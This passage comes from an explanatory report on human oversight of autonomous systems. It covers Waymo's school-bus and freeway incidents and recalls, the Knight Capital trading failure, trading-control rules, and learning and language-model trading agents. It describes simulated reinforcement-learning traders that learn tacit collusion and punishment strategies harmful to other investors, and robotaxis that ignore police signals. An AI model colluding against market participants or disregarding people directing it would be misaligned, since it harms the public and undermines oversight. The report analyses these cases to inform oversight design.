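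Suppose Waymo's cars have half the human rate of fatal crashes. To show this with 95% confidence, they would have to drive about 1.6 billion miles, over which they would have about 8 fatal crashes and human drivers about 16. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in February, this would take nearly eight years. The same test for injury crashes would take about a week, because the benchmark rate is much higher, at 3.77 per million miles. If Waymo prevents 80% of deaths instead of half, roughly 600 million miles could be enough.

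Earlier, weaker evidence comes from simulations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistically the simulation models other road users.

### The school buses

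In most US states, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out a stop arm, because children may cross the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove around a bus that was doing both. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, were recording the same problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* describes a letter in which the school district listed 19 incidents. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated the software. On 20 November the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact (2025).

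Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered its latest fixes sufficient. Waymo announced a voluntary recall on 5 December and filed it five days later. It had already finished sending the new software to the affected fleet on 17 November, so no car had to go to a garage. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told FOX 7 Austin in *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

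The violations continued. The best-documented one shows how a human can make an autonomous car less safe. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached a bus that was picking up children on the other side of an Austin street. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then drove past the bus.

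A Waymo taxi asked remote assistance, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. A car behind the Waymo followed, and nobody was hurt.

The Markey report used this case to question whether remote staff abroad are qualified and whether delays leave them with old images. The agent was in Michigan, so neither problem is likely to explain the mistake. More importantly, the report was right to doubt Waymo's assurance that the software can reject unsafe advice. The assurance holds when someone suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it. But this car had requested help because its software could not interpret the signals with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. If the car had waited until the bus moved, the mistake would have done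 no harm.

Better training for remote staff would help, as would a rule that the car waits if the software indicates, or the agent thinks, that the signals might be on. That rule would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a parked, empty bus, but the delay is much less serious than hitting a child.

Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin total had reached 23 when the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January. In November, NHTSA began a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update.

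This shows that the update didn't solve the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents. The period after the update may have been much longer than the one before, and Waymo's fleet was growing. Austin had already counted 20 incidents by early December, so the rate there seems to have fallen over the winter, though the school holidays account for part of that. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. NHTSA is still at the query stage and has yet to determine why the later incidents happened.

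### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's taxis stayed stopped at junctions without working signals, with their hazard lights on, and traffic built up behind them. Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

The cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said in a blog post a few days later that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But Waymo had also set them to ask remote staff for confirmation in some cases, as a precaution from the early days of the service. The power cut produced so many requests at once that answers came late.

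An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 600 cars are driving in the affected area and 50 staff are free to help them. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so the staff can give 100 a minute. On a normal day, each car needs one answer an hour, or 10 a minute for all the cars, and no queue forms. In the power cut, each car reaches a dark junction after two minutes of driving and requests confirmation every time. That would be 300 requests a minute if no car had to wait. The queue grows until each car waits about four minutes for every two it drives, so about 400 of the 600 cars are standing still at any moment.

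The system in this example fails because it relies on the cars needing help at different times, not because the staff make a mistake or the software makes one at any single junction. Earthquakes, floods and mobile network failures could also make many cars need help at once, when fire engines most need clear streets.

Waymo responded with an update that gives the cars information about local power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer human confirmations. This removes the bottleneck, but it also removes a human check. Removing the check is probably right for a simple rule that the software follows well. Any service of this kind still needs a plan for the next cause of simultaneous requests. For example, cars could avoid the area or park before the queue builds up.

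### Police officers and closed freeways

Two incidents in November 2026 exposed a weakness in another kind of oversight, which is oversight by people on the road with the authority to direct traffic. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, closed for construction. The next day, highway patrol officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 by driving in front of it, and a Waymo tried to pass them. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

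California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else. It had already paused them in May because of construction zones, reported more than a dozen construction-zone cases to NHTSA in June, and resumed service later in the year. The company replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had crashed at the Highway 101 site, and called the episodes "largely isolated".

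*Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported two recalls later that month. They covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. The second defect is serious even though it has apparently not caused a crash, because an officer's raised hand is one of the few ways a person outside a driverless car can stop it at once.

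### How the fleet learns

Like FSD, Waymo's software changes when the company releases a new version, rather than learning from each trip on its own. Engineers test each candidate version's driving, hardware and service operations, and Waymo releases it only if it meets the company's criteria. Waymo also prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to use without a driver.

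Testing can catch a harmful change before it reaches the road, but every car with the same software shares any fault that the tests miss. The school-bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles because all of them could make the same mistake. A good fix spreads just as widely, but the school-bus and freeway cases show that a release can pass a company's tests without fixing the intended problem. Waymo's crash figures also combine all past software versions, so it would take longer to detect from them that a new version was worse.

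Several groups of people therefore remain part of a driverless service:

- Remote staff answer the cars' requests and respond to collisions.
- Engineers train, test and release the software, while mechanics and field crews maintain the cars and recover those that get stuck.
- Police officers and firefighters direct the cars at emergencies, and may have to work around them.
- Regulators investigate and set limits. NHTSA can seek recalls, California's DMV can restrict a permit, and the NTSB can only make recommendations.

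### The four questions for a driverless taxi

1. Who selects the action? The passenger selects the destination and the software selects every movement. Remote staff can suggest a path, and a wrong answer from them can determine what the car does, as it did in Austin.

2. Who carries it out? The software does, including when it follows advice. The only exception Waymo has described is the 2 mph tool.

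3. When can a person stop or reverse it? A passenger can have the car pull over, but remote staff don't watch for danger and can't brake in time to prevent a crash. Police can stop a car if it recognises their signals. Waymo or a regulator can take the whole fleet off certain roads, though California's order came six days after the cars entered the construction site.

4. Does behaviour change after deployment, and who approves the change? It changes when Waymo releases new software, and Waymo approves the release. Regulators mostly judge the result afterwards. California's freeway restriction is an exception, since the DMV wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back on.

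## Knight Capital and automated trading by fixed rules

On 1 August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes, nearly all of them by mistake. The firm lost more than $460 million. The program was highly autonomous, but it followed fixed rules and did not learn from its trades.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the failure in its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

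### How the old code lost its counter

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares and sent some of its orders through SMARS, an automated router. If a customer wanted to buy 1,000 shares, SMARS split this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, perhaps ten of 100 shares each, and sent them to different exchanges. It had to count the shares bought so far in order to stop at 1,000.

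Power Peg, an old function in SMARS, once had a working counter of this kind. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter earlier in the router's sequence of steps and did not retest Power Peg. The old code could still send child orders, but the counter no longer stopped it. The code did no harm for seven years because nothing activated it.

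In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order that determines which function the router runs. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check. As a result, setting the flag to "yes" started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

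### The morning of 1 August

The first signs of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., when some orders for early trading reached SMARS. Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, the eighth server repeated the same few steps:

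1. A customer's order arrived with the flag set to "yes", which started Power Peg.
2. Power Peg sent child orders to the market, and other traders filled them.
3. Another part of Knight's system recognised that the parent order was complete, but did not pass this information to SMARS.
4. Power Peg, with no working counter, sent more child orders.

Only 212 parent orders set off this loop, but they produced 4 million trades, or about 19,000 each.

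Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a natural step, since the new code was the latest change, but it made things worse because the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

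Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). Getco, a rival, helped rescue the firm and later merged with it. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Acting without approval is different from learning

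People at Knight caused Power Peg's behavior, which nobody there expected, by moving the counter, reusing the flag and missing a server. The program did not change itself, and its rules stayed the same as losses mounted. A program that adjusts its trading policy based on feedback might have responded to the losses, for better or worse.

The case also complicates the argument that a fixed program is easier to regulate because it stays as approved. Power Peg's effect depended on a counter and a flag elsewhere in the system, so it could change while the program's instructions stayed the same. Fixed software therefore needs retesting when something around it changes, and its operator needs to know which version is running on each machine.

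### Why people can't approve each order

Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. At five seconds per check, it would have needed about 7,400 people checking at once. People could have approved just the 212 parent orders, but that would not have caught the problem, since there was nothing wrong with those orders. Each child order, viewed alone, would also have looked ordinary, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares.

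Human oversight of fast trading happens mostly in advance. People set limits on how much a program may trade, and other software blocks any order that exceeds them. During the day, people monitor the totals and can shut the program down with a kill switch.

The Knight account where the unwanted trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic block at that limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately.

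Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions but not their limits, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from, because the account also held positions from other sources. The staff were on the loop but had no clear instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system.

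### How a position limit stops a runaway program

Suppose a customer orders 1,000 shares at $20. A faulty router sends 50 child orders a second, each for 100 shares, and never stops by itself. If every order is filled at once and the price stays at $20, the firm buys $100,000 of shares a second.

| Control | Time until the program stops | Shares bought | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of $50,000 for each order | 45 minutes, when staff disconnect it | 13.5 million | $270 million |
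| Alert after 5 seconds, then a person takes 2 minutes to disconnect it | 125 seconds | 625,000 | $12.5 million |
| Automatic position limit of $1 million | 10 seconds | 50,000 | $1 million |
| Automatic check of all child orders against the parent order | 0.2 seconds | 1,000 | $20,000 |

The limit on each order never takes effect, because every child order is worth only $2,000. It would catch a different mistake, such as a trader typing 100,000 shares instead of 1,000. Knight's control on the price of individual orders didn't apply to the 212 parent orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

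The check against the parent order works best in this example, but it depends on an accurate count, which Power Peg had lost. A position limit is a useful second barrier because it can work even when the cause of the buying is unknown.

Position limits also need careful design. If the exchange takes a second to confirm each trade, a limit that counts only confirmed trades will let through another $100,000 of orders. A limit based on purchases minus sales can miss even more. Knight's purchases exceeded its sales by only about $350 million, but the two totaled $6.65 billion.

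### The US market access rule

The SEC had already adopted a rule for this kind of risk, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through their connection. They must:

- block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm as a whole
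- block erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders that exceed price or size limits, whether one at a time or over a short period
- have controls to ensure that they meet other regulatory requirements
- keep a written description of their controls, review them at least once a year, and have the chief executive certify that they comply.

The rule had begun to apply to Knight a year before the failure, and the firm had assessed itself as compliant. In that assessment, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any source.

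The rule's main duties do not appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026. In July 2025 the SEC sought to renew approval of the rule's paperwork in *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025), which estimated that the rule covered about 500 firms. Its estimates of their compliance costs add up to about $46 million a year, a tenth of what Knight lost in one morning, though the full cost of building good controls may be higher.

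Compliance is still uneven. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, found that some firms had set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds. A small broker with a $10 billion threshold would go bankrupt long before reaching it.

### The EU's technical standard

The EU's rules are more specific about how firms should control their programs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, sets these duties for investment firms that use algorithmic trading:

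- **Before deployment.** The firm tests the program away from its live systems, and a designated person authorises its use. The firm sets limits on the program's orders and positions, and on how many products and trading venues it can use.
- **Before each order.** Automatic controls block orders with unusual prices, values or sizes, and cap the number of messages. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.
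- **During trading.** The trader in charge and an independent risk team both monitor the program, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
- **In an emergency.** The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality".

Five seconds is quick for a person, but at its average rate Knight would have made about 7,400 trades in that time. The alert is therefore mainly useful for notifying people that an automatic block has stopped something, or that they need to stop something the blocks missed.

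RTS 6 doesn't appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026 either, but in February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, published non-binding guidance on it, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The guidance followed a review of firms' controls after a sudden 2022 market crash in the Nordic countries. ESMA expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, partly to prevent loops. This check would directly address the fault in Power Peg.

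ESMA also distinguishes soft blocks, which warn traders but let them override the warning, from hard blocks, which traders can't override or avoid by splitting up an order. Firms must have hard blocks. This seems right for a limit that protects the whole firm, because a trader who is sure an order is correct may be the one who made the mistake.

ESMA considers a firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading if a program sets an order's price, timing or quantity, even when a person must authorise every order. A program that only points out an opportunity is exempt if the execution isn't algorithmic either. A supportive agent can therefore fall under RTS 6, whereas the restriction in Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to a decision in which a loan officer is genuinely involved.

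### What stopping costs

Stopping a program doesn't undo its completed trades, so the firm in the example with the $1 million limit still owns 50,000 shares, and its customer wants only 1,000. If the price falls by 3% as the firm sells the other 49,000, the firm loses about $29,000. Knight's loss was about 7% of its combined positions. A firm in this situation can sell quickly and push the price down, or sell slowly and risk the price falling for other reasons.

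Stopping a trading program can also interrupt a pair of trades meant to balance each other. Suppose the program buys shares in one oil company and sells shares in another, so that a change in the oil price has little effect on their combined value. If the kill switch takes effect between the two trades, the firm is left with an unplanned bet on oil.

Other investors may also suffer. Many trading firms continuously offer to buy and sell, which provides liquidity, the ability to trade easily without moving the price much. If one of these firms withdraws, the remaining offers may be worse. If a sharp fall in prices triggers many firms' limits at once, buyers could disappear when sellers most need them. Waymo had a similar problem when every car needed help at the same time and its remote staff became overloaded.

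RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut a program down without disrupting the market, and to plan for the positions left behind. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA explains that a firm should be able to withdraw all of its orders, or any subset of them, with a single decision. A false alarm does less harm if the firm can stop only part of its system. SMARS generally accounted for about 1% of US share trading or slightly more, so disconnecting it alone would have been much less disruptive than shutting down all of Knight. Waiting cost Knight an average of about $10 million a minute, which is a strong reason to disconnect first and find the cause afterwards.

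### The four questions for Knight's router

1. Who selects the action? The customer chose which shares to buy or sell and how many. SMARS decided how to split the order and where to send it, and on 1 August it also selected millions of trades that no customer had asked for.

2. Who carries it out? SMARS sent the orders without anyone's approval, and exchanges and other trading venues executed them.

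3. When can a person stop or reverse it? Staff could have set automatic limits in advance or disconnected SMARS during the failure. After a trade was complete, they could generally get out of the position only by trading again at the market price.

4. Does behaviour change after deployment, and who approves the change? SMARS didn't learn from its trades, but Knight's staff could change its code. Nobody checked the installation that caused the failure. Under RTS 6, a firm must record who made each material change to its trading software and who approved it.

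## Trading agents that learn in volatile markets

Unlike Knight's router, some trading agents learn from their gains and losses. This helps when the market changes, but it also makes the agents harder to test.

### The learning cycle

Reinforcement learning repeats four steps:

1. Observation. The agent takes in prices, trading volumes and its own position.
2. Action. It usually picks the action with the highest estimated value, and occasionally tries another at random (exploration).
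3. Reward. It receives a score, such as the profit after costs.
4. Update. It moves its estimate for that action towards the reward.

The simplest update is V ← V + α(r − V), where V is the estimated value of an action, r is the latest reward, and α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If V is 2, the reward is 5 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.3. The estimate would never change if α were 0, and would always equal the latest reward if α were 1.

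Suppose a program buys shares that have risen over the past hour. This has worked well, so V, its estimate of the reward from such a purchase, is +2. Then the market reverses, and every such purchase brings a reward of −2. After n updates with learning rate α, V equals −2 + 4(1 − α)ⁿ.

| Updates since the reversal | V at α = 0.1 | V at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
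| 2 | 1.24 | −0.56 |
| 4 | 0.62 | −1.48 |
| 6 | 0.13 | −1.81 |
| 7 | −0.09 | −1.89 |

The fast learner's estimate turns negative after two losing trades, and the slow learner's after seven. A higher learning rate looks better here only because the rewards contain no noise.

Now suppose the market stays the same, but each reward varies randomly and independently around its average with variance σ². Each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old estimate and adds a share α of the new reward, so in the long run the variance v of the estimate satisfies v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ². This gives v = σ² × α/(2 − α), which is about 0.05σ² at α = 0.1 and 0.25σ² at α = 0.4.

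If the purchases really earn +1 on average, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 4, the slow learner's estimate has the wrong sign about 14% of the time and the fast learner's about 31%. The fast learner would often abandon a good strategy because of a few unlucky trades.

No single learning rate suits every market. When market conditions change, a trading agent has to forget old patterns, but it can detect that a pattern has ended only from the same noisy rewards it learns from. Engineers can make the learning rate rise after surprising losses, but losses caused by chance would raise it too.

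The calculation also assumes that the agent keeps taking the action. In practice, an agent that wrongly estimates that an action loses money mostly stops taking it, so it gets few new rewards that could correct the error. Underestimates can therefore last much longer than overestimates, which the agent soon corrects because it keeps taking the actions it overrates.

### Learning, retraining and responding

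People call several different things "adaptive" in trading:

- **Live learning.** The agent updates itself while it trades, so its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, can differ from one order to the next.
- **Periodic retraining.** The firm collects data, trains a new version and releases it, as Waymo does with its taxis.
- **A fixed model with new inputs.** A program that halves its orders whenever volatility doubles will trade differently on a wild day, but it has learned nothing.

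On that volatile day, all three might cut their orders in half. Someone could tell them apart by giving the agent the same market data a month later. A fixed model would respond as before, apart from any built-in randomness, while a model that learns as it trades might respond differently.

Agents built on language models usually have a fixed model, but some also keep notes. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes FinMem, a research system that gives its model a layered memory of past events. If notes about losing trades change later choices, the agent is adaptive in this report's sense, even though nobody has retrained the model.

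### RBC's Aiden

Aiden is a trading system from RBC Capital Markets, part of the Royal Bank of Canada, and the bank's research centre, RBC Borealis. It went live in autumn 2020. WatersTechnology's *Inside RBC's Aiden project* (2021) describes five years of experiments with deep learning before the launch. Clients choose which shares to trade and how many, then Aiden splits the order into pieces and times them. SMARS did the same job at Knight using fixed rules.

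RBC Borealis' *RBC Capital Markets announces the launch of Aiden Arrival* names two versions of Aiden. Aiden VWAP aims for the volume-weighted average price, the average across all trades in the share over a period, with larger trades counting for more. Aiden Arrival aims for the price when the client's order came in.

Suppose a client orders 100,000 shares when the price is $20. Aiden has to balance the cost of pushing the price up against the risk of waiting. If it pays an average of $20.03, the client has paid $3,000 more than at the $20 arrival price. A natural reward would be the negative of that cost, so that cheaper purchases score higher. RBC doesn't appear to have published the actual reward formula. *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos* explains only that the program tries different approaches and gets feedback through rewards and penalties.

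The constraints are similarly vague. The DESK's *RBC Capital Markets launches Aiden Arrival algorithm* mentions "guardrails" without listing them. The client's order also sets a limit, since Aiden should stop at 100,000 shares. But Knight's lost counter shows that such a limit needs its own check.

The most important question for oversight is what Aiden changes in use, and RBC has only partly answered it. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* states that the system learns from its experiences in the market and adjusts to changing conditions in real time. The DESK goes further and describes Aiden Arrival as learning in real time. That suggests live learning, but a policy that RBC trained earlier and then froze could also adjust its orders from second to second. RBC does not seem to have disclosed how often the policy changes, who tests a new one, or whether staff can restore an old one.

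Nearly all the public information about Aiden comes from RBC or from trade publications repeating its claims. A promotional article in The TRADE announced that Aiden VWAP was available to clients in the UK and Europe, and the bank has planned to extend the technology to currencies and interest rates. This is reasonable evidence that RBC finds Aiden useful, but no independent comparison seems to be public, so it is only weak evidence that clients get better prices than they would from a well-designed fixed program. RBC could settle this by randomly assigning similar orders to Aiden and an older algorithm and publishing the difference in cost.

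### Collusion without communication

When several learning agents trade in the same market, each agent's rewards depend on what the others do. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such a market to see whether the agents would learn to compete less.

In each period, two trading programs find out the true value of an asset and choose how much to buy or sell. "Noise traders" place random orders. Another group of investors responds only to the price, much as small investors who follow charts might. A market maker sees the total of the programs' and noise traders' orders and sets the price. Each program then makes a profit or loss.

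A simplified example shows why the programs might gain from holding back. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and every 1,000 shares the programs buy raises the price by $1.

| A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $8 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $6 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | $7 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

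If each trader considers only its own profit in that period, both buy 4,000. A cartel would have both buy 3,000, but then either trader could gain by buying more. The outcome is collusive if both stay at or near 3,000 despite that incentive.

The programs in the simulation use Q-learning, which extends the earlier update. They keep an estimate, Q, for each action in each situation, and count future profits as well as the latest one: Q ← Q + α(r + ρ × max Q′ − Q). The term max Q′ is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, and ρ is the weight on future profits. Dou and colleagues set α at 0.01 and ρ at 0.95. A situation consists of the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. The programs can't send messages and have no information about who else is trading.

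Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions in each market, continuing each one until the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods. In a market with little noise, the programs earned about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make, and their profits were about 10% higher than under competition. These figures are consistent because even a perfect cartel gains only modestly. In the example above it gains 12.5%, and 75% of that is a little over 9%.

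### Price triggers and over-pruning

In markets with little noise, a form of punishment kept the programs from competing. Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single period, and it made extra money at the other's expense. In the next period both programs traded aggressively and did worse than usual, then returned to cautious trading. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared. The price was each program's only sign of what the other had done, so this is strong evidence that the programs were reacting to prices.

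The programs reach this pattern without reasoning about punishment. Early in training, both favour aggressive trades, but these move prices so far that the estimated value of trading aggressively falls. Random exploration then reveals that cautious trades earn more after a moderate price move. Cautious trades also keep the next price move moderate, so the habit reinforces itself. After a large move, aggressive trading still has the higher estimated value, so the programs trade aggressively, which works as a punishment.

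In noisy markets the programs also earned collusive profits, but when one was forced to deviate, the other did not react. The cause was the lasting underestimate described earlier. Suppose a program places a large purchase and the noise traders happen to buy as well. The price overshoots, the program takes a big loss, and it rarely tries a large purchase again. If the noise traders happen to sell, the program makes a big profit and overrates large purchases, but repeats them often enough to correct the estimate. These accidents affect large orders most, so both programs drop them too readily. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity".

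Which mechanism appears depends on how much the price reveals:

| | Many investors who respond only to price | Few such investors |
|---|---|---|
| Little noise | Price triggers | Over-pruning |
| Much noise | Over-pruning | Over-pruning |

Noise hides what the other program did. When there are few investors who respond only to price, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders. Informed traders then have to trade carefully to avoid revealing that value, so the price again consists mostly of noise. The extra profit was largest when noise was very low or very high. It shrank as Dou and colleagues added more informed traders, although in the low-noise market it began to shrink only at about four informed traders.

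Collusion also made prices less informative and markets less liquid. In the low-noise market, each program earned about 54 units per period on average, all of it from the investors who respond only to price. Only about 5 of those units came from collusion, and the investors would have lost the rest under competition too.

### Whether real markets would behave this way

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves rule out any agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the ordinary meaning of the word, particularly for over-pruning, where two programs separately make the same mistake. But other investors get worse prices whatever the behaviour is called. The lack of agreement that makes Brown reject the word is also why Dou and colleagues see a gap in the law, because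 antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent.

A more serious problem is speed. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period a second, that would take between about eight months and 1,600 years, and no real market stays the same for that long. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them. This would solve the time problem, but the programs would then have to learn to collude with simulated rivals and keep colluding when they met other firms' programs. Newer algorithms also learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms setting product prices and found that collusion could emerge within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, the learned punishments were strong enough to make a one-period deviation unprofitable.

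The choice of algorithm also matters. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), several standard learning rules reached competitive prices in a product market where Q-learning colluded. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that coordination broke down when Q-learning programs faced language models. Simulated financial trading also provides some counter-evidence. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), a learning market maker won business by narrowing the gap between its buying and selling prices.

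Real markets have many firms, which should help less if their agents make the same errors. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that this may happen when agents are trained on similar data or run the same model. Fifty firms with one supplier could behave more like a few traders.

For programs like Aiden, the closest research is *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), which studies two agents that must each sell a holding by a deadline. If both sell gradually, both get better prices. But an agent that has sold most of its holding has little left to retaliate with, so threats should matter less towards the end.

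Dou and colleagues describe their simulations as a "proof of concept", which seems right. The simulations show that learning traders can reach collusive profits without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens outside a simulation. There seems to be no known confirmed case in a real financial market.

### Language models that trade

Since 2025, companies and researchers have also let language models trade in live markets. For each decision, the agent's software puts the latest prices, news and positions into a prompt, and the model replies with an order or a decision to wait. Some services involve the customer more directly in the decision. Hong (2026), in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*, reported that Scalable Capital customers can trade by prompting Claude or ChatGPT.

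The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, in which six models traded cryptocurrencies with the same prompts. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a test in which ten models traded currencies, a stock index and precious metals. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) provide the largest record in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, which covers two systems their own company built, DX Terminal Pro and DXAP. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated share account with live prices.

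| Test | Capital | Duration | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | $10,000 for each model | 18 October to 3 November 2025 | Starting balance | From +22% to −59%; four of six lost money |
| HKU | $100,000 for each model | Six weeks from April 2026 | The other models | From +9.9% to −15.1% |
| DX Terminal Pro | 4,984 ETH (a cryptocurrency) from users, in 3,505 accounts | 21 days, February to March 2026 | Starting balance | 16.2% of accounts made a profit |
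| DXAP | Mostly simulated, $10,000 for each agent | 69 days, June to August 2026 | Human small investors on the same exchange | 41% of trades made money in the last four days, against 50% for the humans |
| Jia and colleagues | Simulated | 11 March to 28 August 2026 | A fund tracking the S&P 500 index | +34.5%, against 14.4% |

The Alpha Arena models together lost about 30% of their money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reported that ChatGPT had the worst loss, at 63% instead of 59%. HKU's announcement doesn't include trading costs or an outside benchmark, and it credits the best return to Qwen in one passage and to Kimi in another.

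Fees mattered a great deal at DX Terminal Pro, which charged 2.3% on every swap. Buying a token and selling it at the same price cost about 4.5%, so 15 such round trips with a whole account would halve it. The median account returned 0.49 times its money, although users as a group withdrew 92% of the ETH they had deposited. Fees accounted for about a third of the losses at DXAP, where agents lost $217,000 from 8 June to 26 July with a fee of 0.055% per trade and would have lost $148,000 with no fee. These results are more believable because they reflect badly on the company that published them.

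The only clear success in the table, Jia and colleagues' account, is weak evidence of how well language models trade, because it ran on deterministic fallbacks, which are preset rules used when the language models aren't making the decision. The account also fell further from its peak than the index fund did.

Other live tests were discouraging. *AI-Trader* (2025) found that most of the six models it tested across three markets had poor returns and weak risk management. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that high scores on general benchmarks did not carry over to trading.

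### Why short contests prove little

If ten traders had no skill and their returns over six weeks varied by chance with a standard deviation of 8%, the best would on average gain about 12% and the worst would lose about 12%, a gap of nearly 25 percentage points. The gap in HKU's test was 25 points. Luck alone could easily produce the same ranking, though this doesn't show that the models had no skill.

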